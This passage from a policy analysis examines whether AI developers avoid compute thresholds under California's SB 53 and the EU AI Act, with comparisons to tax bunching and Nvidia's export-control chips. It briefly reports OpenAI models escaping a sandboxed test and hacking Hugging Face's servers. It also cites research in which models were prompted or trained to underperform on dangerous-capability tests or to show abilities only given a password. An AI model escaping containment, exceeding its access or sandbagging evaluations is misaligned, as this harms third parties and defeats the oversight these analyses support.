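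| US, merger notification (Kepler and colleagues) | Review before the merger | About 40% more deals than expected just below | Partly reporting, through the declared price |
| France, 50 employees (Garicano and colleagues) | Works council, profit-sharing, other duties | 9% fewer firms at each size above | Assumed real |
| France, 50 employees (Gourio and Roys) | As above | 2.4 times as many firms with 49 employees as with 50 | Assumed real |
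| France, 50 employees (Aghion and colleagues) | As above | 5.7% less innovation | Assumed real |
| France, 50 employees (Askenazy and colleagues) | As above | Peak at 49 disappears in payroll records | Mostly reporting |
| France, 50 employees (Moreau) | As above | Visible break in firm sizes | Partly reporting |
| Italy, 15 workers (Schivardi and Torrini) | Stricter dismissal rules | Slightly slower growth just below | Probably real |
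| Italy, 15 workers (*Firm size distribution in Italy*) | As above | Different power laws on each side | Unclear |
| India, 10 workers (Amirapu and Gechter) | Labour regulations | Break in firm sizes that is hard to see | Unclear |

Responses tend to be larger where firms can easily adjust the measured quantity and outsiders can't easily check it. The table's estimates use too many different units to prove this, so the best evidence comes from comparisons within a single country. In Pakistan, the self-employed moved away from the notches more than wage earners, whose employers also report their pay. Saez found the same contrast in the United States. In France, firms adjusted the headcount on a tax form that nobody checked and left the payroll records accurate.

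A firm's incentive to stay below a threshold depends on how much more likely it is to be caught evading tax above it than below it. In Spain, firms in the industries with the best paper trails bunched the most just below the €6 million threshold, where inspectors checked invoices less often. Restaurants could hide cash sales on either side of the threshold, so they had less reason to stay below it.

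By this standard, California's threshold gives a developer little reason to stay below it to escape inspection, because crossing it does not trigger inspections. Staying below would mainly spare the developer from having to publish documents and from the liability that comes with them. The European threshold is more like the Spanish one, because the AI Office's small evaluation unit will probably look first at the companies that have notified the office.

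## Whether AI developers have kept training runs below the thresholds

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has shrunk a training run, or chosen how to count the compute it used, to stay below a compute threshold. But outsiders do not know enough about enough models to rule this out.

### What a test would need

The French employment data contained 9,916 firms with exactly 49 employees. A similar test for AI would need many models, accurate compute figures, and a comparison with the period before each law.

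A rough calculation shows how many models it would take. Suppose planned training runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with n models in each factor-of-ten range. The band from 0.9 to 1 times the threshold would then normally contain

n × log₁₀(1/0.9) ≈ 0.046n

models. If a compliance cost of $1 million led every developer with a plan up to 14% above the threshold to drop into that band, they would add another

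n × log₁₀(1.14) ≈ 0.057n

Random variation in the normal count is about √(0.046n). The excess is twice that size once n reaches about 57, or about 226 if only half of those developers respond. Both values of n are calculated as if the researcher knew every model's compute exactly.

Comparing training runs from before and after the thresholds were set is also difficult. The 10^26 threshold dates from October 2023, when the largest known models had used a few times 10^25 FLOP at most, so there is no earlier distribution around 10^26. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 two months later, when only a handful of models had reached it. The compute used in training runs has since grown about fivefold a year, which would have changed the distribution even without any law.

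Rounded compute figures also make it hard to tell whether a training run was below a threshold. In November 2023, shortly before the EU agreement, the start-up Inflection announced that it had trained its Inflection-2 model with about 10^25 FLOP. A company that rounds its compute to the nearest power of ten can appear to be right at the threshold when its actual total was above or below it.

### The models near 10^25 and 10^26

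Most outside counts come from Epoch AI's public database. In May 2026, CSIS used it to count three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. But Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cited Epoch AI for about 30 public models above 10^25 in April 2025, including two above 10^26. The number of models ever trained above a threshold cannot fall from about 30 to about 18, so the larger count probably includes models that Epoch AI believed were above the threshold but for which it had no precise estimate.

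If fifteen models were spread evenly between 10^25 and 10^26, the 10% band below 10^26 would contain 0.7 of a model. If every developer up to 14% above 10^26 moved into that band, they would add 0.9. Avoidance would be easier to see at 10^25, the European threshold, where the same duties justify a larger percentage cut in compute. At the same density of models, a compliance cost of $1 million would remove two or three models from the range just above 10^25, and a cost of $10 million would remove six or seven, a gap that someone with exact compute figures might notice.

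Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence, and it expects even the best grade to be accurate only to within a factor of about three. The lower grades may be wrong by a factor of ten or thirty. Suppose a model used 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP, and its estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimate has a 47% chance of falling above the 10^26 threshold and only a 6% chance of falling between 0.9 and 1 × 10^26. If fifty developers had all stopped at 0.95 × 10^26, only about three of their estimates would fall in that range.

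Some models have much more reliable compute figures. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and Nvidia published the parameter and token counts of Nemotron-4 340B, which imply about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. These are open models from 2024, and their developers had little to hide. Developers of closed models have the most at stake, but they usually publish none of these numbers, so the figures for their models are the least reliable.

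The database is also selective. Kumar and Manning explain that it includes only models that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, historically significant or the best at something. New models can take months to be added. They regard their counts as closer to a minimum, especially for models well behind the frontier. A model would be among the easiest to miss if its developer kept it below a threshold and published little about it.

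A few models are known to be above 10^26, so the threshold did not stop every developer. The two in the April 2025 count were probably xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Their developers did much of the training in 2024, when President Biden's executive order still required companies to report such runs.

### Forecasts and later counts

Kumar and Manning forecast that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. For 10^25 FLOP, they forecast 103 to 306 models, with a median of 165. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

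They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of an estimate of 3.4-fold, which they trusted more, and another of 6.3-fold. They assigned 40% of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% to training models for release in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

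The count of models above 10^26 rose from two to three between April 2025 and May 2026. It would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year from then until the end of 2028 to reach the low end of the forecast, and 3.6-fold a year to reach the median. Neither rate is impossible, since the forecast is for more models to be added each year than the year before, but growth has been slow so far.

Avoidance would produce such a shortfall, and Kumar and Manning warned that regulation might make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds. But secrecy or a shift of compute from training to serving customers would produce the same shortfall in the public count. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because additional post-training gave better returns at the time than a larger main run. OpenAI released GPT-5 before Governor Newsom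 signed SB 53.

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year would use training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run at the time. The median forecast stays almost flat, at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, because the cut-off rises as the largest run grows.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and that some had used far less. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that a 10^26 threshold could miss some capable models. He acknowledged that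 Anthropic would give up some competitive advantage by publishing the information.

McCandlish's post did not name any models, give totals, or explain how Anthropic counts compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, links to a follow-up that McCandlish apparently wrote the same day and reports that his figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. That rules out the simplest explanation, that he was counting only the main training run.

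The word "most" allows for some larger models. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of AI companies' training compute, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, being above 10^26. He thought several earlier versions of Opus were probably below it.

Nesov first guessed that the main run for the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He later considered what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that, and lowered his estimate of the model's active parameters from 650 billion to about 450 billion. Even a careful outsider's estimate of the compute used to train a well-known model can evidently be off by a factor of four.

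### Why the Claude models might be below 10^26

Better algorithms alone could explain McCandlish's statement. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 about 13 months later. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day as McCandlish's post, includes a chart showing that Anthropic's pre-training loss has fallen over time. Falling loss with modest compute suggests that training has become more efficient. A chart of each model's loss against its compute would be stronger evidence, because a chart over time can't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

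The cost of running a model gives developers another reason to keep it small. A model with 300 billion active parameters uses about 6 × 10^26 FLOP to process a quadrillion tokens for customers, six times the American training threshold. Halving the active parameters saves 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or $300 million at $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, compared with perhaps $1 million to $10 million in compliance costs. Anthropic also sells models in several sizes, so most of its releases could be below the threshold even if its largest are well above it.

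A shortage of chips can also keep training runs below a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time would have fallen below California's threshold. DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on chips that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market, had strong reasons to limit its use of compute whatever California did.

The counting method could matter even with post-training included. McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic counts the compute used to generate synthetic data or a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI make new versions by continuing to train old ones. California adds the compute from those stages together, so a company that counted only the latest stage could wrongly treat a model as below the threshold. Nesov also suggests that one version of Opus may have learned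 partly from the larger Mythos model, whose own training compute would probably not count toward Opus's total.

Deliberate avoidance is the least convincing explanation. Anthropic published a compliance framework under SB 53 in December 2025, so it already accepts the law's developer-level duties. Keeping another model below 10^26 would exempt it from little more than a transparency report, and it usually publishes a long safety report with each major model. A company trying to avoid the threshold would also train its models just below it, but McCandlish said that some models were far below it. Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold of 10^25, which it says would cover more Claude models.

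A large company can gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, so that request doesn't prove good faith. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, but he acknowledges that the company can't see those developers' training data.

| Explanation | What Anthropic's records would show if it were correct |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Newer models reach a lower loss with the same or less compute, under one counting rule throughout |
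| Cost of running the models | The models below 10^26 are mostly the cheaper ones, and planners chose their size from expected use and prices |
| Counting method | Some totals rise above 10^26 when Anthropic adds generated data, reinforcement learning attempts or earlier versions |
| Avoidance | Several totals are just below 10^26, and managers cut larger plans after discussing the threshold |

More than one explanation could be true of the same model. Comparing companies would help distinguish avoidance from efficiency, because a developer with less than $500 million in revenue has fewer duties to avoid. If only the higher-revenue developers' models clustered just below 10^26 operations, efficiency would be a poor explanation. The comparison would need accurate compute totals from both groups.

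### The Hugging Face incident and California's reporting rule

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He was referring to the conditions for reporting an incident, not to training compute.

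Two parts of the law could have excluded the hack. An incident has to involve a frontier model, so the compute threshold applies. It also has to be a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 limits to four cases. The first is when someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters and this leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly summarised in a 2025 analysis as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

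SB 53's definition of an incident seems to have been enough to exclude the hack. The public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: nobody has to report an incident without death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the law exempts safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. The second reason is weaker, because the exemption covers only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. An official could have argued that the models' deception was reportable, but would still have had to show a greater risk of catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

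According to IT之家, McCandlish instead blamed reliance on the 10^26 FLOP compute threshold for leaving the incident outside the rules. He could be right that the threshold would also have excluded it, but OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved, and McCandlish has no access to its figures.

Neither the August hearing in Sacramento nor its background paper settles this. The paper, California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists the compute, revenue and harm conditions together but does not identify which one the hack failed to meet. At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that no frontier company had met the law's "thresholds" when the law passed. If she meant the compute threshold, outside estimates contradict her. In October 2025, the month after Newsom signed the law, the Carnegie Endowment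 reported that analysts already placed a few models above that threshold, including some from OpenAI.

California's November 2026 report on strengthening its AI laws recommends changes that would address both possible gaps. The state's announcement of the report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), proposes wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, but doesn't attribute the gap in July to either condition. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI also wants a stronger law.

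On the public evidence, the incident definition excluded the hack, but it is unclear whether the compute threshold did too. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack in November, and the case could reveal the models' compute totals if they become relevant. Even a total below 10^26 would not show that OpenAI had chosen it to avoid SB 53.

### Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market

The AI industry does have one clear case of design around a threshold, in the hardware used for training. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its processing score had to be at least 4,800. The score is

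peak trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The export controls restricted a chip only if it met two conditions, one on its processing score and one on how fast it exchanged data. Nvidia's A100 met both and needed a licence. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The company openly described it as meeting the government's "clear test for reduced export control". Nvidia later made the same change to the H100 to produce the H800, which was not restricted even though its score of about 15,800 was more than three times the limit.

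BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange condition. It restricted every data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. It also introduced lower limits that accounted for performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

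Nvidia responded with three more chips, each just below a different limit.

| Chip | Processing score | Performance density | Nearest limit | Distance below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 2% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 | 3.5% |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing score. But Nvidia gave it the H100's full data-exchange speed of 900 gigabytes per second, which no longer counted, and faster memory than the original H100, which had never counted. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip runs a finished model, so the H20 was much better at running models for customers than its score suggested.

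Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit to enable AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or data-exchange speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. The Trump administration then changed course, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

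These chips are recognisable as responses to the limits without a statistical test, because Nvidia publishes their specifications, the unrestricted versions are available for comparison, and the company said what the A800 was for. None of this evidence exists for a training run that ends at an undisclosed total near 10^26 FLOP.

Nvidia also had far more to gain from staying below a limit than AI developers do. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the licence requirement began, hundreds of times the $10 million given above as a high estimate of the cost of crossing a compute threshold. Nvidia also could not sell a chip above the export limit to China without a licence, whereas a developer can release a model above 10^26 FLOP in California as long as it publishes the required documents.

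## How threshold rules can be written to reduce avoidance

Legislators can make a compute threshold less tempting to avoid by changing its level, how much duties increase above it, what the law measures, or how likely officials are to notice a wrong figure. The most debated proposal of 2026 changes the level.

### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed safety duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the American states. The spending test would cover a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells very little, which California's revenue test leaves in the lighter tier. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous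 AI deployments*, the proposal would cover only a small number of companies.

A draft federal bill with the same compute threshold leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reported that Anthropic had been circulating it to lawmakers. The company soon promised to rewrite the clause overriding state laws, but not the threshold, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

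David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, objected to the 10^25 figure. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, he argued that large companies could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

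This objection is weak against the June proposal, which exempts any company below both size limits. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's state and local government relations, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching either limit, although WIRED wrote that a handful of promising ones might.

The leaked bill is more open to this criticism. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes two tiers of developer and a $500 million revenue test. But the bill's basic category, "frontier developer", has no minimum size and includes anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained or started to train a model above 10^25 FLOP. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and one model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore be covered. If its duties resembled those in California's lower tier, it would have to publish a short transparency report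 and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework. That is probably a lighter burden than Sacks implies.

Sacks has a better point about the future. Training with 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million at the price used in the earlier calculations. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, the same training will cost about $3 million in three years and $1.4 million in five. Even so, the top of Kumar and Manning's forecast range is 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and most start-ups rent or adapt other companies' models instead of training their own.

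A start-up could also fall under the bill by fine-tuning a model, because the draft counts fine-tuning. Under wording like Illinois's, a company that lightly fine-tuned Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model might become a frontier developer. Congress could prevent this by copying California's definition or the European one-third rule.

A lower threshold also moves the incentive for bunching to a lower level of compute. By the earlier calculation, the range of plans worth scaling back is wider at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^26, and even a compliance cost of $100,000 would affect plans up to 14% above 10^25. Large companies would gain little by keeping a few small models below the new threshold, because Anthropic wants their twice-yearly risk reports to cover every model they offer to outsiders. Start-ups in the leaked bill's lower tier would have more reason to stay below the threshold.

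When a lower threshold applies to only one kind of model, developers can avoid it by building models that fall just outside the definition of that kind. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Cohere, which develops language models, warned in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that developers could keep the share of biological data low enough for the higher general threshold to apply instead.

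### Splitting the jump into steps

Suppose crossing 10^26 FLOP brings $10 million in compliance costs all at once. Legislators could instead impose a quarter of the duties at 10^26 FLOP and another quarter each time compute doubles. The table uses the same break-even calculation as before.

| Design | Threshold | Added compliance cost | Plans worth scaling back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 10^26 FLOP | $10 million | Up to 48% above |
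| Four steps | 10^26 FLOP | $2.5 million | Up to 23% above |
| | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $2.5 million | Up to 16% above |
| | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | $2.5 million | Up to 11% above |
| | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | $2.5 million | Up to 8% above |

If developers' planned compute is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the four steps affect about 40% more plans than the single jump, because they give developers more places to stop. But no developer cuts its compute by more than 19%, compared with 32% under the single jump. A developer that stops just below the second, third or fourth step also has the earlier duties, so officials know about its model.

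The first step can be very cheap. If the only duty at 10^25 FLOP were a notification costing $33,500 a year, as BIS's estimate implied, it would affect only training runs planned at up to about 8% above the threshold. Officials would also learn which models were approaching 10^26.

A charge can rise gradually from zero at the threshold, which replaces a notch (a jump in cost) with a kink (a change in the rate at which cost rises). New York and Illinois make large developers pay a share of the cost of running their schemes. If a state charged 1% of the compute bill above the threshold, a developer just over it would pay almost nothing, and only plans within 1% of the threshold would be worth cutting back to it. This approach doesn't work for most safety duties, because a developer can't do a small fraction of a task such as writing a safety framework.

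California has both increased and reduced the jump in duties at its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from a few weeks before it became law, lists the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. They excluded foundation models below the threshold, which made the jump larger. They also required only a simpler transparency report from developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which made the jump smaller for those developers. The state's November 2026 report on strengthening its AI laws recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. If California adopted them, a developer just below the threshold would already have some of the duties, so it would gain less by staying there.

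### Delaying the duties

A grace period also makes crossing a threshold less burdensome, but it has to be much shorter than France's five years and should apply only to a developer's first crossing, not to each model. If each new model had its own six-month grace period, a developer could avoid the duties indefinitely by replacing its model every five months. A single six-month period would give a company time to write its first safety framework and hire auditors. Incident reporting takes less preparation and could start immediately.

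According to Constantin, OpenAI has asked California to make SB 53 require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents while they are still training or evaluating them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during an internal test, so a rule with a grace period that started at release would not have covered that incident.

### Measuring the company instead of the model

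The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument that frontier AI rules should apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as high annual spending on AI research or compute, regardless of the size of their models. This would remove many of the difficulties in counting compute. For example, a company that distilled one model, merged two others and trained a fourth in three stages would only have to add up what it spent.

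Accounting rules also leave room for choice. A developer that rents chips for research records the full cost that year, but one that buys $3 billion of chips and expects them to last six years records about $500 million a year. Only the first would be likely to exceed a $1 billion threshold for research spending. Anthropic's current test of "AI-derived revenue" is similarly hard to apply to a company that adds AI features to its office software without charging separately for them. SB 53 uses total revenue, which is easier to establish. But it counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company on course for $505 million could start a large contract in January instead of December and stay in the lower tier for another year.

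The size of the threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. The company's 2026 proposal raised the revenue threshold fivefold and dropped capital spending. California's legislators also raised the revenue threshold fivefold when they amended SB 53.

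Large companies aren't necessarily dangerous, and a small laboratory could train a dangerous model, so most proposals combine company size with compute. A law that covers only developers above both thresholds spares more companies, but a developer can avoid it by staying below either one, much as Nvidia avoided the 2022 chip export rules with the A800. Covering every developer above either threshold makes the law harder to avoid but more likely to include harmless companies.

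### Testing what a model can do

A law could instead cover any model with dangerous capabilities, however little compute went into it. Developers could then no longer use distillation or better algorithms to stay outside the rules. Anthropic thinks such a threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposes fixed compute thresholds. Its August 2026 article, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, asks Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, write a capability-based definition and update it regularly.

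However, a developer can influence the result of a capability test. A model with no tools and one attempt at each problem will usually score lower than the same model with a web browser and a hundred attempts. A developer can also deliberately make a model underperform. In 2024, researchers led by Teun van der Weij prompted leading models to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on harmless tests. They also trained models to show particular abilities only when the user supplied a password.

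A low score doesn't prove that the developer was trying to avoid the threshold, because ordinary safety training also lowers scores by teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. Independent testers can reduce this problem if the developer gives them a version without that training and enough time and compute to test it thoroughly. This is expensive, and the developer usually still knows the model better than the testers do.

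Cohere proposes a threshold that would move automatically to cover the models scoring in the upper percentiles on regularly updated tests. A developer would find it hard to aim just below this threshold, since the cut-off would depend on what its rivals released. But ranking models this way doesn't measure danger. If a law covered the top 10% of 100 models and rivals then released ten better ones, nine of the original ten would drop out even though they were no safer than before.

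### Letting a regulator designate models

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent experts. The Commission must consider criteria that include the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer that stops just below 10^25 FLOP therefore can't be sure that its model won't be designated.

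The Commission has used a similar power over online platforms. The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that a platform is a "gatekeeper" once it passes limits on size and users, but the Commission may also designate one that falls short. It did so in April 2024 for Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, after an investigation of almost eight months. In that time, at the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, the compute needed to match a given AI model would fall by nearly half. If the Commission took as long to designate an AI model, the developer might be about to replace it by then.

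Designation also gives officials wide discretion. They might go easy on a politically favoured company or single out an unpopular one, and a developer that follows the rules in good faith can't know in advance whether the full duties will apply to it. Anthropic's proposal contains safeguards that would help, although Anthropic wrote them for an agency with power over dangerous models in general. The agency would have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in court.

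Officials also can't designate a model they have never heard of, so designation works better if developers must also file a simple notice at a lower threshold.

### Keeping the threshold current

Legislators have to decide on a threshold's purpose before anyone can update it sensibly. If the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. With the compute needed to reach that level halving every 8.4 months, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 1.4 × 10^25 after two years. If the aim is to cover only models close to the largest, and the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 over the same period. Anthropic's request for 10^25 fits the first aim, and Sacks's objection fits the second.

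Heim and Koessler say that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but that regulators should raise it if the models it covers turn out to pose little risk. They also consider cheaper compute a reason to raise it, because more small developers can then reach the threshold, and they are less able to afford compliance.

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, commented on a draft of California's frontier AI report. To make updating easier, it recommended a clause stating the law's purpose, periodic reviews, and a body with the information and expertise to make the changes. SB 53 has the first two but gives no official the power to make changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that legislators replaced this power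 with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, another concession to opponents.

The Department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and the state's November report already points towards a wider scope. The Carnegie Endowment published separate advice the same month. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the choice of which companies the law should cover among the early decisions that will shape it for years.

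The European Commission can change its threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. This is much faster than passing a new law, but as of April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to using this power.

Hashim criticises the leaked American bill for going to the other extreme. It would override the states' frontier AI laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Anthropic's June proposal was more flexible. It would have required an agency to review, at least once a year, which developers the rules cover.

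Frequent updates to a threshold can themselves encourage avoidance. If officials announce in March that a lower threshold will apply to any model whose training starts in September or later, developers will hurry to start in August. Applying the new threshold to every model still on the market removes the incentive to rush, although companies will object that they planned their training under the old rules.

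### Disregarding steps taken to avoid a duty

Someone may find a way around even a carefully drafted rule for counting compute. Tax law deals with the same problem through general anti-avoidance rules, which let courts or officials disregard a step taken mainly to reduce tax. In an early American case, Evelyn Gregory set up a company in 1928, used it to transfer shares to herself at a lower tax rate, and dissolved it six days later. The Supreme Court disregarded the company in 1935 because it had no business purpose. Congress wrote a version of this principle into the tax code in 2010, and Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU also have general anti-avoidance rules.

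General anti-avoidance rules in tax law have a mixed record, because courts hesitate to impose a tax that the detailed rules don't. In 2005, Canada's Supreme Court let a trust company keep the tax savings from buying C$120 million of trailers and leasing them back to the seller, because the government had not shown clearly enough that the arrangement defeated the purpose of the law. Canada strengthened its rule in 2024.

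British VAT law shows why a test of motive can be hard to apply. Until 1997, officials could treat artificially separated businesses as one only if they were satisfied that avoiding VAT was a main reason for the separation. Parliament then removed that condition, and officials now look at the financial, economic and organisational links between the businesses, which are easier to establish than a motive.

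Since 1978, American merger regulations have included a general anti-avoidance rule, which disregards any device that companies use for the purpose of avoiding notification. Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each in 2019 to settle claims that they had structured the roughly $6 billion sale of Toshiba's medical business to get around the notification rules. Together, the payments were less than 0.1% of the sale price. The rule also hasn't stopped the bunching of deals that Kepler and colleagues found just below the notification threshold.

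A general anti-avoidance rule for compute thresholds could disregard steps a developer takes mainly to lower its count that leave the training essentially unchanged. It could apply if a company divided a run between two affiliates, or published a synthetic dataset the day before training to qualify for the European exemption for public data. It should not apply to a developer that trains a smaller model or finds a more efficient algorithm. Tax law makes a similar distinction. Someone who works less to stay under a tax threshold owes no tax on the income they never earned.

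Specific rules are better for gaps that drafters can already identify. The Digital Markets Act forbids companies from splitting up a service to stay below its thresholds. California could add affiliates' compute together, as it already does with their revenue, so nobody would have to prove why a company divided the work among them.

A general rule also works only if officials discover the avoidance, which requires audits and records that can reveal a developer's true total. Biden's executive order required companies to report computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, as well as large training runs. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size takes about 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. Officials can't learn from a list of clusters what each one trained, but they can see who has the means to cross the threshold. The cluster requirement covered only machines in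 a single data centre, so a company could have spread its chips over several sites to avoid it.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to keep compute thresholds, but only as an "initial filter". Crossing the threshold would alert regulators to a model and require its developer to study the risks. The precautions the model needs would then depend on capability tests and risk assessments. Capability tests can't yet serve as the filter themselves, because a filter has to be inexpensive and work early.

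The online publication Transformer similarly argues that, without a filter, a regulator looking for dangerous capabilities would have to test every new model, and start-ups would be least able to afford the tests. The number of users can't serve as the filter because it is known only after release.

Cohere replies that compute is a poor guide to both capability and risk. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs can improve a model without more compute, and a weak model can do harm if a hospital uses it carelessly. For example, Cohere notes that Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many. Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the weakness of compute as a guide, because the Llama model trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on only 3.5 trillion. By the standard formula, Falcon used about five times as much compute. That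 is still much more compute for a worse model, though both models were below the European threshold.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that Biden's threshold of 10^26 FLOP had no strong technical basis and will soon cover far more models than intended. It cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models could exceed the threshold as early as 2027. Officials could reduce the number of models covered by raising the threshold, as Transformer suggests, but that wouldn't address the Center's objection that efficient training lets capable models stay below it.

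That second objection has become stronger since 2024. Transformer assumed that year that new dangers would appear first in the models with the most compute, but McCandlish has since disclosed that some models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier. Heim and Koessler, also writing in 2024, recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% more, but reinforcement learning has since made that advice outdated.

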